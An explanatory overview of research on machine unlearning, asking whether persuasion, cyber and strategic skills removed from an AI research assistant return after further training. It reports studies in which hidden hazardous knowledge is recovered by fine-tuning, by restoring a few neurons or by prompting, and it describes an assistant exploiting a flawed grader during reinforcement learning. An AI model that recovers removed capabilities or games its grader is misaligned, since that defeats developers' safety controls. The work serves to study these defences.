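# Whether removed skills return when an AI research assistant is trained further

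## Removing a skill from a research assistant, and how it can return

An AI research assistant is a system, usually built on a large language model, that does part of a researcher's work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on handing AI safety research to such systems, lists writing code, running experiments, designing evaluations and red teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) as examples. Some researchers propose making powerful AI systems safer by removing abilities that the systems do not need for their work and that would be dangerous if their goals turned out to be bad. For a research assistant, the candidates for removal are persuasion, cyber skill (finding and exploiting software weaknesses) and strategic skill (planning around what other agents know, want and will do).

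The usual way to remove a skill is machine unlearning, a family of methods that make a trained model lose chosen knowledge or skills but keep the rest. Experiments since 2024 show that unlearned knowledge often comes back after a little more training, but they used ordinary language models and mostly tested factual knowledge. No published experiment seems to have taken a research assistant without these three skills, trained it further on research and measured what returned.

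### The proposal

In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a forum post about his joint experiments with Aghyad Deeb, Fabien Roger lists information that developers should probably remove from a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which store what the model has learned). The list includes known classes of software vulnerability, known persuasion strategies, known jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safety training) and anything about how a misaligned AI could gain power. Without this information, a model would have more trouble seizing control if it tried.

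*Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*, an earlier post, argues more generally for limiting models to the knowledge their application requires. Developers cannot foresee or provoke every failure before release, but a model that lacks an ability cannot misuse it, even when it fails in a way they missed. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes an older, related plan called STEM AI, in which a model is trained only on abstract science, engineering and mathematics so that it never has to model human beings.

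The skills chosen for removal come from accounts of how people might lose control of AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) lists deception, persuasion, and combined expertise in programming, cybersecurity and AI research, and says better long-term planning could compound the danger. Because AI research is on that list, an assistant that works on AI keeps one of the dangerous abilities by design. Roger's list also makes exceptions for systems that work on cybersecurity, defences against persuasion or conceptual alignment research. The proposal easily fits an assistant for materials science, but one that does red teaming for a safety team may need many of the skills the developer wanted to remove.

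Anthropic has a similar interest, focused on misuse by people. Its *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the aim of limiting access to knowledge of subjects such as cybersecurity and virology as precisely as possible while preserving it for trusted users. However, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) argues that unlearning has fundamental limitations and cannot be a complete way to control what AI systems can do.

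A developer may want to train such an assistant further to improve its research, teach it a new tool, or move it into a new field. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* models AI development as a sequence of agents, each more capable than the last. A developer who has removed skills from one version can repeat the removal on every successor, or can build the next version from that one and rely on the skills staying removed. The second option takes less work, but it succeeds only if further training does not bring the skills back.

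### How unlearning works

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes ideal unlearning as retraining a model from scratch on all the original data except the part to be forgotten. That costs too much for a large model, so unlearning methods start from the finished model and try to approximate the result. *Position* (2026), which treats capability control as a goal separate from alignment, classifies unlearning as a learning-based method, alongside filtering the training data and putting filters around the running system.

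An unlearning method needs two collections of examples. The forget set contains the data whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set contains data on which performance should stay as it was. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, write the usual objective as

L = L_forget + λ × L_retain

Training adjusts the weights to make L small. L_forget is small when the model does badly on the forget set, as the method defines "badly", and L_retain is small when the model still does well on the retain set. λ sets how much L_retain counts relative to L_forget. When λ is high, the model stays useful but may forget little, and lowering λ strengthens the forgetting at the risk of damaging the model's other abilities.

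Gradient ascent is the simplest choice for L_forget. A language model predicts the next word or piece of a word, and its loss on a text is high when it gave low probability to what came next. Ordinary training lowers that loss in small steps. Gradient ascent instead raises the loss on the forget set, so each step makes those texts less probable. The procedure has no built-in stopping point, and a model pushed too far loses much more than the target skill.

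Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats each forget text as an answer that a rater has rejected, and trains the model to give that text less probability than the original model did. The updates shrink as the probability falls further below its starting value, so they fade out before they wreck the model. Qian and colleagues use SimNPO, a simplified variant, to represent the whole gradient-ascent family.

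Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the inside of the model. When a model reads a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), and these numbers, the activations, are what later layers have to work with. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced RMU with a loss for each set:

L_forget = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over tokens t in the forget set

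L_retain = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over tokens t in the retain set

Here h(t) is the activation at a chosen layer of the model being changed, h₀(t) is the original model's activation at the same layer, u is a fixed random direction, and c is a scale. The method pushes activations on hazardous text towards a large, meaningless vector that later layers cannot process, while keeping activations on other text at their original values. Li and colleagues found that changing three layers was enough, and they concede that RMU may therefore hide knowledge more than it removes it.

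Their choice of retain set is also relevant to later training. They had assembled retain sets of harmless biology and computer science text, close in subject to the forget sets, but used general Wikipedia text instead. RMU performed better with Wikipedia because a retain set too close to the forget set could teach the model the unlearned knowledge again.

### WMDP and the recovery fraction

The same paper introduced WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which is the test used in most of this research. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, each with four options, so a model that guesses scores 25%. Experts wrote the questions to cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, and left out the most sensitive material. The cybersecurity questions follow the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to finding a weakness, writing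 code to exploit it and keeping control of the machine afterwards.

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three open models, none of them strong by 2026 standards. They also tested the models on MMLU, a general test of academic subjects. The scores are percentages before and after unlearning.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
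| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

For comparison, LLMU, which relies on gradient ascent, lowered Zephyr-7B's cyber score only to 39.5 but also lowered its MMLU score to 44.7. RMU is much more precise, but it greatly lowered scores on the virology and computer security parts of MMLU, which the MMLU average doesn't show. The loss in computer security would affect a research assistant that has to write secure code.

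The recovery fraction measures how much of a removed ability later training restores:

recovery fraction = (score after further training − score after unlearning) / (original score − score after unlearning)

The recovery fraction is 0 when nothing has returned and 1 when the model is back at its original score. Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's cyber questions fell 15.8 points to 28.2, so a rise to 36.1 would be a recovery fraction of 0.5. Because the drop was so small, a single point on the test changes the fraction by about 0.06, and small recoveries on these questions deserve some suspicion.

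The recovery fraction measures how much of a removed skill returns, but not why. Regrowth, the return of a removed skill during later training, can have several causes, including the new data teaching the skill. Relearning is the narrower case in which the skill returns faster or more widely than the new data alone could teach. To distinguish relearning from the effect of the new data, an experimenter needs a control model that never had the skill and gets the same further training. It also helps to give that training to the original model, since research training might raise its score too, and such a gain could push the recovery fraction above 1.

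### Four routes by which a skill returns

Unlearning may leave the knowledge in the weights and add something that blocks it. Further training would then only have to remove the block. Qian and colleagues suggest that standard methods create one shared block for everything being unlearned, so retraining on part of that material restores all of it. They tested this on a classifier with 145 parameters that sorts points on a plane. Unlearning two groups of points, A and B, together reduced its accuracy on A from 1.00 to 0.02, and retraining on B alone raised it to 0.93. When they unlearned the groups in stages, which should create separate blocks, the same retraining raised accuracy on A only to 0.30.

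That result favours the inhibitor account, since only the order of unlearning had changed. However, a toy classifier is very different from a language model, and more overlap between the groups also meant more recovery, so some of the return may be ordinary generalisation from neighbouring points. In a real model, the return of facts that the new training data neither contain nor imply indicates that suppression has been undone. Qian and colleagues test for this with a method from Deeb and Roger, in which they split a set of independent facts, retrain the model on one part and question it on the other. A control model that never learned the facts should stay at chance.

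Removal can also delete the facts but leave the structure that organized them. A commenter on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* imagined precisely removing all information about Harry Potter from a model. This might leave a hole of exactly that shape, which a small amount of Harry Potter text could then fill. Roger replied that such a hole is not reassuring if a misuser, or the model itself, can exploit it to recover the information. A model with this leftover structure would need some material from the removed field before it recovered anything, but it would then learn the field from fewer examples than a control model that never knew it. Independent facts missing from the new material, such as the exact year of an event, should stay lost. If they also return, the information was probably suppressed rather than removed from the weights.

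The quality of the removal matters much less when the new task rewards the skill. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model makes many complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose a program automatically grades an assistant's experiments. An attempt that finds and exploits a flaw in the program earns a high score, so training strengthens a cyber skill that the developer didn't intend to teach. Even a flawless removal only lowers the level from which the skill starts to grow. The skill should grow with the number of rollouts and appear only where it raises the score. A control model that never had the skill should acquire it at about the same pace, and fixing the flaw should stop the growth.

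Finally, a model can rediscover the removed knowledge by working it out again while it solves a problem. Zhao and colleagues study this by making a model unlearn a well-known algorithm and then giving it a programming task that calls for that algorithm. Rediscovery differs from the other routes because no weights change during the attempt. The ability appears after long reasoning but not when the model has to answer at once, and it is gone in the next session unless someone has saved the work. Roger argues that removing information cannot prevent rediscovery, and expects it to become more common as AI systems become more capable. If RL rewards the rollouts in which rediscovery happened, the method passes into the weights and rediscovery becomes regrowth.

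A skill can return by more than one of these routes in a single training run. If performance jumps in the first few steps and then climbs slowly, that would suggest that training first undid the suppression and then taught the skill again, but only a comparison with the control models could confirm this.

### Knowledge and skill

Knowledge here means facts, and skill means the ability to use them. WMDP tests knowledge. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks what it would need to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its facts into the steps of an attack. Deeb and Roger focused even more on facts in their own experiments by removing WMDP's skill-based questions. The proposal for research assistants concerns skill, so most of the evidence is only indirectly relevant to it.

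People disagree about how far results on unlearning facts apply to skills. Roger argues that skills rest on information and that a developer could remove them in the same way as facts. For example, writing Python takes knowledge of its syntax, and writing recursive functions takes familiarity with certain patterns, which current models could not easily invent for themselves. A commenter replied that arbitrary facts and skills seem to use different kinds of circuit inside a model, so they might also respond differently to unlearning. *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs* also treats the two separately, because a fact links concrete things while a skill is a more abstract pattern of behaviour. Its author knew of little work on editing skills.

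Skills are also harder to locate in the training data. A reader commenting on *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs* pointed out that a model might learn to conduct cyberattacks from individually innocuous computer science textbooks, which would leave no obvious forget set. Roger concedes that removing information does not help when the permitted and forbidden uses draw on the same knowledge, as with student hacking competitions and real attacks.

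Facts and skills probably return in different ways. Nobody can deduce an arbitrary date, so a lost fact that reappears without being taught was most likely suppressed rather than erased. A skill can come back through practice, and research involves plenty of debugging, planning and anticipating objections. Experiments on facts may therefore understate how much RL on research tasks would restore.

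There is even less evidence on persuasion and strategic skill, because WMDP has no questions on either. A developer would first have to decide which texts belong in the forget set. Accounts of negotiations, wars and elections teach something about what other people want and will do, but so does a referee's report on a scientific paper, which would have to go in the retain set.

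## Fine-tuning on some removed facts brings back others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, introduced the test of retraining a model on some removed facts and questioning it on others. Earlier researchers had retrained unlearned models and measured how many steps or examples it took for the removed knowledge to return. A quick return looked suspicious, but they had no threshold for what counted as too quick. Their retraining examples also came from the same material as their test questions, so the retraining might have taught the model the answers again.

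### How the test works

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. Their example is the question of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. The right answer is 1948, but imagine a second world in which it is 1949 and a model trained there. If unlearning really removes the fact, the two models' weights should not differ afterwards in any way that depends on the answer. With Y for the answer, θ for the weights of the trained model and U for the unlearning method, the condition is

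I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The definition only works for facts that nobody could guess. Anyone with a rough sense of history knows that the organization is not a million years old, and a model can work that out from everything else it has read.

Nobody can compute this quantity directly for a large language model, so the test estimates it. The experimenter collects independent facts, meaning that someone who knew all but one still couldn't guess the last. After applying unlearning to all of them, the experimenter splits them at random into two groups, T and V, retrains the model on T and questions it on V. Deeb and Roger call this "retraining on T".

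A good score on V would prove little if the facts in V were not independent of those in T. If T included the date of a peace treaty and V asked when the war ended, retraining would teach the model the answer. When the facts are independent, T cannot supply the answers to V, so any correct answers must come from what was already in the weights. Training on T can still improve the score on V because the same unlearning run covered both groups. If that run gave the model a general tendency to answer badly in this field, training on T weakens that tendency, which also raises the score on V.

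They built four datasets:

- Years: major events of the twentieth century and their dates.
- MMLU: the subjects of the general academic test, sorted into ten categories that share little information.
- WMDP-Deduped: WMDP without its skill-based questions and without questions that draw on the same piece of information.
- Random Birthdays: invented people with random years of birth.

In each run, T had 628 questions and V had 157. Deeb and Roger used plain sentences to unlearn the facts and multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model, so a method could not succeed just by making the model worse at handling one format.

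The researchers mainly used Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, and tried three unlearning methods on it. RMU scrambles the model's activations on hazardous text. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The third, random incorrect answers, trains the model on false statements made from the wrong options of each question. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than 5% of its original value. For the retraining, they tried six learning rates (which control the size of each adjustment to the weights), made six passes through the data and kept the best score on V.

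As a control, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never seen the invented birthdays. Its best score on V was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. The difference is only slightly larger than the test's margin of error of about 5.5 points, and keeping the best of several runs raises any score a little. So retraining on the birthdays in T does not teach a model the ones in V.

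A similar control for the other datasets would need a Llama 3 that had never been trained on text about their subjects. Historical dates are also less independent than random ones, since a model that learns when several battles took place can narrow down the date of another. Some of the recovery on Years could therefore come from inference, though inference seems unlikely to restore most of a set of exact dates.

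### What came back

| Method | Effect of unlearning | Recovery rate, facts from pretraining | Recovery rate, invented birthdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | clear drop in accuracy | at least 88% | high |
| Gradient difference | clear drop in accuracy | at least 88% | below 35% |
| Random incorrect answers | smaller drop | at least 88% | below 35% |

Llama 3 learned the facts in Years, MMLU and WMDP-Deduped during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. On all three datasets, retraining brought accuracy back nearly to its original level, whichever method Deeb and Roger had used to remove the facts.

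People usually quote the 88% as the share of the original accuracy that came back. The exact definition is

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

The 88% is a lower bound across methods and datasets, so most of the individual results were higher. However, the recovery rate is higher than the recovery fraction. Suppose that the original model scores 80%, with or without retraining, and the unlearned model scores 30%. A recovery rate of 88% then means a score of 70.4% after retraining, which is a recovery fraction of about 0.81. If nothing had come back, the recovery rate would still be 37.5%. The gap is wider for a model that originally knew less. If it started at 45% and fell to 28%, a recovery rate of 88% would be a recovery fraction of only 0.68. Most of the lost accuracy returned in both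 cases, but the figure doesn't mean that 88% of the removed knowledge was still there.

Unlike the facts in the other datasets, hardly any of the birthdays came back after removal with gradient difference or random incorrect answers. Deeb and Roger had to teach Llama 3 the birthdays in an extra round of fine-tuning before removing them. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, though they tried only one dataset of this kind. The result shows that the test can produce a low score, so the high scores on the other datasets are not just a product of the procedure. It also means that researchers who teach a model invented facts and then remove them will probably overestimate how well their method works on knowledge from pretraining.

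Deeb and Roger tested whether the methods failed because they had to protect the model's other abilities. They made RMU stronger and stronger on the Years dataset, but retraining still brought back the dates, even when accuracy on the retain set had fallen to 25%, which makes a model useless. Retraining often brought them back even when they dropped the retain set from the training objective.

They also tested whether retraining recovers knowledge that they knew was still in the model. They taught a model the birthdays by adjusting only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then made it unlearn some of the birthdays by adjusting only the second half, which left the stored birthdays intact. Other people's birthdays served as the retain set, so the model had to block particular people's birthdays rather than all birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35% on the removed birthdays but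 was 82% on the others. Retraining quickly raised accuracy on the removed birthdays to 83%.

Methods designed to withstand fine-tuning did not clearly do better. RepNoise adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material so that later training has less to build on. After a longer search for good training settings, Deeb and Roger recovered as much accuracy from a RepNoise model as they got by fine-tuning the original. They also retrained the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that WMDP's creators had released, and recovered most of what it had lost. Most of the hazardous knowledge was therefore still available to anyone able to fine-tune that model, although Li and colleagues had argued that unlearned models are safer even after a jailbreak because they lack such knowledge.

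A high score on V shows that the facts were still in the weights, but a low score would not show that they were gone. If a method blocked each fact in a separate part of the model, practice on T might leave the blocks on V in place. The retraining data also came from the removed field and had the same format as the test, whereas a developer who trains an assistant on research would not normally include a quiz on the removed material. The results therefore show that the knowledge can be recovered, but not how easily research training would recover it.

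### The inhibitor hypothesis

Qian and colleagues proposed that the removed facts share a block, which would explain why retraining on one group of facts brings back another. They call this block an inhibitor because it suppresses the model's answers in certain contexts until retraining switches it off.

Besides the toy classifier, the researchers tested a tiny language model with a single attention layer, which lets a model use earlier tokens to predict the next one. The model predicted sequences of three symbols, and unlearning reduced its accuracy on what follows the symbol *a* from 0.91 to 0.33. Retraining on a different removed symbol, *b*, raised accuracy on *a* to 0.76. When the researchers unlearned the two symbols in stages, the same retraining raised accuracy on *a* only to 0.51.

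They then copied parts of the model that had gone through staged unlearning into the ordinary unlearned one. Copying the attention weights alone transferred almost all of the resistance, and a version of the model without an attention layer hardly relearned anything across symbols. In this small model, the resistance therefore seems to come from the attention layer. They did not repeat the copying experiment in a large language model.

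Their remedy, Layered Unlearning, aims to create several inhibitors instead of one. For a forget set split into groups A, B and C, it has three stages:

1. Unlearn A, and keep B, C and the usual retain set intact.
2. Unlearn A and B, and keep C and the retain set intact.
3. Unlearn A, B and C, and keep only the retain set intact.

The first stage can succeed only with an inhibitor specific to A, because the model still has to answer questions about B and C. The second stage can add an inhibitor that covers A and B, and the third can add one that covers all three. Retraining the model on C later switches off only the last inhibitor, so the other two still suppress A. Retraining on A switches off all three inhibitors, so B and C return as well. The hypothesis therefore predicts that recovery spreads in only one direction, which an experiment can test.

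Qian and colleagues tried this on Zephyr-7B with RMU and with SimNPO, which lowers the probability of the forget texts. They used WMDP, MMLU, and Deeb and Roger's Years dataset. The WMDP results are below, as percentages, and guessing gives 25%. "Questions" means retraining on multiple-choice questions, and "text" means retraining on the corresponding documents.

| Method | Retrained on C, tested on A: questions | Retrained on C, tested on A: text | Retrained on A, tested on C: questions | Retrained on A, tested on C: text |
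|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 43 | 50 | 45 | 49 |
| Layered RMU | 26 | 36 | 50 | 54 |
| SimNPO | 52 | 55 | 50 | 54 |
| Layered SimNPO | 42 | 47 | 41 | 40 |

The prediction holds well for RMU. Retraining the layered model on questions from C left its score on A at about the level of guessing, while retraining it on A brought its score on C back to 50%. That is slightly higher than with plain RMU, so the layered version is no better in this direction. Layered SimNPO gave partial protection in both directions. The hypothesis can explain this too, because the second stage may create an inhibitor for B alone instead of one for A and B together. But since the hypothesis allows both outcomes, the SimNPO result adds little support for it.

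Retraining on raw text was a stronger attack on the RMU models than retraining on questions. After retraining on C, the layered model scored 36% on A with text, compared with 26% with questions. After retraining on B, it scored 44% with text and 31% with questions. Qian and colleagues suggest that text realigns the model's internal representations more directly, which would explain why the format matters less for SimNPO. This is a concern for an assistant that continues to learn from scientific papers, since papers are closer to raw text than to questions. However, the text in this experiment came from the removed material, which ordinary research papers may barely cover.

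The order of the groups also matters to a developer using the method. The safest plan would be to start by unlearning whatever is most dangerous and least likely to appear in later training, and to end with whatever research training will probably involve, such as debugging and secure coding. Nobody seems to have tried this, and Qian and colleagues split their groups at random. The plan would also fail if later training included anything from the first group.

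Layered Unlearning takes more computation, needs careful tuning at every stage, and gets harder as the number of groups grows, because the model has to tell every pair of groups apart. Qian and colleagues used one fixed setting for their attacks. That was enough to break RMU and SimNPO, but Deeb and Roger had to search more widely to break RepNoise. A similar search might recover more removed knowledge from the layered models. The experiments also did not include retraining on data unrelated to the forget set. Qian and colleagues suspect that the layered method mainly removes the advantage an attacker gets from related data, and they leave retraining on harmless data to later work.

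### Inside 23 unlearned models

The retraining experiments provide only indirect evidence of an inhibitor, through changes in scores. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for the mechanism inside unlearned models. They published the work on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog on 23 November 2026, and Shone did it as part of the company's fellowship programme. They studied single neurons, small components that each add a fixed vector to the model's internal signal in proportion to how active they are. After comparing each neuron in an unlearned model with the same neuron before unlearning, they concluded that most of the methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

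Shone and Dunlap tested 23 publicly released checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from which unlearning was supposed to have removed cyber knowledge. They used the 1,987 cybersecurity questions in WMDP, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026), a news report on the study. In the standard version of the test, the model picks one of four lettered options. By that measure the knowledge seemed to be gone, as the models' accuracy fell towards the level of guessing while their general performance held up.

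Shone and Dunlap then dropped the letters from the same questions and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still came first on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

Guessing would rank the right answer first on only a quarter of those questions, so a majority is strong evidence that some knowledge remained. It does not show how much, since a model that had lost nearly half of its correct answers would still count among the 14. Some right answers may also rank first because their wording is more plausible, and only a comparison with a model that had never learned about cybersecurity could separate that effect from real knowledge.

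They found two patterns inside the models. The methods with the best results on the standard test work like a backdoor, a hidden response triggered by a particular kind of input. After unlearning, certain neurons become 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text but remain weakly active on other text. Their activity adds noise that disrupts how the model calculates the answer. This is close to Qian and colleagues' idea of a context-dependent inhibitor, and RMU trains for a very similar effect by pushing activations on hazardous text towards a random vector.

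Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR (a method meant to withstand later tampering) produce the other pattern, in which the model seems to work out the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that these methods amplify neurons that are already active on all kinds of text, by 3 to 50 times, or by up to several hundred times with TAR. The damage therefore spreads beyond cybersecurity. Because weakening the block would improve the model's predictions on ordinary text, later training on almost any subject favors weakening it.

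Shone and Dunlap also changed the suspected mechanisms to see whether the answers would return. In some models, restoring a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning put suppressed answers back in first place, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The restored neurons seem unlikely to have brought the missing knowledge with them from the original model, because there were so few and Shone and Dunlap's companion article found that models spread each fact over many neurons.

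Another experiment is less open to this objection. Unlearning with two methods, K-FADE and CUT, shifted the model's internal signal on cybersecurity questions in one common direction. According to 凤凰网, removing that direction raised the share of questions for which the model ranked the right answer first from 32–47% to 72–84%. One direction could hardly contain the answers to hundreds of questions, so the answers must have come from the rest of the model.

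Those starting shares are also below half. If they count the same questions as the main result, models like these would fall outside the 14 and look as if they had lost the knowledge, although most of it was still there. So we can't assume that removal succeeded in all of the other nine models. But as the Russian business site Inc. Russia points out, the study does not prove that complete removal is impossible. It covers only particular models and methods.

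A separate Microsoft Research study reached a similar conclusion by prompting models. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes models that passed standard tests of forgetting but gave different results when researchers changed the questions and used strategic prompts. The researchers recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026). That figure is a maximum, so it does not show how often such prompts work in general.

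### From facts to skills

The retraining and neuron experiments support each other because they have different weaknesses. Retraining always leaves some doubt about whether the new data taught the answers. Changing a few neurons involves no new data, but it shows only that the knowledge is present. Developers want to know whether training would bring it out, and Deeb and Roger showed that it can. Together, the experiments make a strong case that common unlearning methods mostly suppress factual knowledge from pretraining in small open models. They do not establish this for the much larger systems that developers would use as research assistants, and Shone and Dunlap did not study Anthropic's commercial models.

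They establish even less about skills. Shone and Dunlap did not test whether their models could give an attacker practical help, and Deeb and Roger's test does not cover skills. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of a skill that is hard to divide into two groups of tasks that share little. A model that practises some programming problems gets better at others, even if no earlier version could solve them. If an unlearned model improved on V after practising T, nobody could tell how much of the skill it already had before the practice.

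Neuron experiments could rule out practice as the reason a skill returns. If restoring a few dozen neurons let a model write a working exploit that it had failed to write before, the model would have improved without any practice. The same approach might work for persuasion and strategic skill, but someone would first need to develop a good test for each skill and a method that appears to remove it.

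## Training on harmless or unrelated data restores hazardous knowledge

Deeb and Roger retrained their models on material from the removed field. Several groups have also tried harmless data that lacks the removed knowledge, such as ordinary web text or school mathematics. Of the laboratory experiments, these most closely resemble a developer restoring a skill by accident, although they used small models and ordinary fine-tuning, and mostly tested knowledge rather than skills.

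### Benign relearning

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studies "benign relearning", in which removed knowledge returns after a model is trained on harmless text that does not contain it. The paper focuses on attackers who can fine-tune a model but do not have the removed material. A developer could cause the same relearning by accident.

In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues removed WMDP's biology and cyber material from Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. They then picked 15 WMDP questions, looked up public articles on topics the questions mention, such as influenza A, and had GPT-4 write paragraphs of general knowledge about those topics. GPT-4 also checked the paragraphs and removed anything that answered a question. After fine-tuning the unlearned models on this text, they asked the models 70 WMDP questions (30 on cybersecurity and 40 on biology) without the answer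 options. GPT-4 graded the written answers from 1 to 10.

After gradient ascent the average grade was 1.27, and the harmless text raised it to 6.2. In a second version they unlearned with LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest alone. These are the results for Zephyr-7B:

| Method | Original | After unlearning | After harmless text | Recovery fraction |
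|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 | 0.83 |
| Gradient difference | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 | 0.85 |
| NPO | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 | 0.83 |

Some of this gain is probably a return to fluent English. When Hu and colleagues asked how someone could compromise a smart home, the unlearned model produced a string of broken characters and scored 1. After relearning, it wrote a general essay on the risks of smart homes, which would not help a burglar much but scored 6, compared with 7 for the original model's answer. Hu and colleagues also had no control model for WMDP, so a little of the gain could come from the new text itself.

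Their Harry Potter experiment shows more clearly that fine-tuning can restore removed knowledge rather than teach it anew. They trained Llama-2-7B on an excerpt from one of the novels until it could reproduce the text, then made it unlearn the excerpt. After fine-tuning on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, the model could again complete passages from the book, sometimes word for word. The facts, such as birthdays and character traits, could not have taught it the book's wording, and a control model that had never memorized the excerpt did not improve after fine-tuning on the same facts.

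In another test, the relearning text left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". Before this training, the unlearned model answered "Emily" to a question about the character. After 400 steps it answered "Hermione Granger", but after 1,600 steps it answered "Dolores Umbridge". Recovery can therefore peak partway through training, and a developer who tests only the final model may miss it.

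Hu and colleagues concluded that relearning works better when the new text is related to the removed material. After unlearning by gradient ascent, their model scored 24.7% on WMDP's multiple-choice questions. Training it on relevant general knowledge raised the score to 47.8% when the text was in English and 43.8% when it was in German. Training on gibberish left the score at 25.1%, about the level of guessing.

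They also looked for the cause in a toy experiment with lists of first names that contained the pair "Anthony Mark". After the model had unlearned the lists, they trained it on fragments that ended in "Anthony". The model then produced "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test if the pair had appeared seven times in each list, but never if it had appeared only once. Unlearning had made both names improbable without removing the link between them.

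### Ordinary web text

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) applied RMU or LLMU unlearning to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then fine-tuned the models on OpenWebText, a collection of ordinary web pages not chosen to match the removed material. The table shows WMDP scores in percent for the original model, the unlearned model and the model after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning.

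| Model and method | WMDP cyber | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, LLMU | 42.0 → 14.3 → 41.8 | 66.3 → 18.5 → 66.2 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 42.0 → 10.6 → 41.1 | 66.3 → 14.6 → 65.7 |
| Llama, LLMU | 46.6 → 1.0 → 47.1 | 71.0 → 3.0 → 72.7 |
| Llama, RMU | 46.6 → 6.0 → 46.8 | 71.0 → 10.8 → 72.0 |

The recovery fractions all lie between 0.97 and 1.03. The fine-tuning took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor, and most of it may have been unnecessary. In a parallel experiment, Doshi and Stickland used Wikipedia articles to unlearn biology as a whole, and found that 100 steps of training on web text usually restored all of it. They do not give a step count for WMDP.

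Many of the scores after unlearning are well below the 25% expected from guessing, because the models often gave no usable answer and the test counted that as wrong. Llama with LLMU answered only about 2% of the cyber questions but got 51% of those right, slightly better than the original model did overall. It may have lost very little knowledge, in which case training on the web text mainly got it to answer questions again. RMU removed more knowledge. When Llama with RMU answered a biology question, it was right only 30% of the time, so its return to 72% must come from regaining knowledge as well as answering more often.

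OpenWebText's pages cover many subjects, including biology and computer security, so it is not entirely unrelated to WMDP. But a hundred training steps on random pages could hardly teach a model biology from scratch. This matters for research assistants because developers often mix general text into later training to preserve a model's other abilities, and doing so could undo the removal.

### Topic or sentence form

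BLUR, a later benchmark, sorts relearning data into three tiers by relevance to the removed material. The most relevant tier restored the most, which seemed to confirm that topic decides how much returns. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments and found two problems with the comparison. The tiers differed in size, so one pass through a larger tier meant more updates to the model. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement could miss the peak.

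When Yoon and colleagues gave every tier the same number of training steps and kept each tier's best score, the middle tier did almost as well as the top one, and the clear ranking by topic disappeared. For Harry Potter, even "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as passages about the characters. Keeping the best score favours noisy runs, which may have helped the weaker data a little.

They propose that sentence form matters more than topic, and measure it by counting the single-character edits that turn one sentence into another:

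similarity = 1 − (number of edits) / (length of the longer sentence)

To test this, they used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They took a Llama-2-7B model trained on all of them and made it unlearn ten authors. The test questions gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. They then compared two kinds of relearning data:

- Same topic: other questions about the ten removed authors, such as where they were born. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23.
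- Same form: the full-name question, asked about authors the model was supposed to remember. The average similarity was 0.45.

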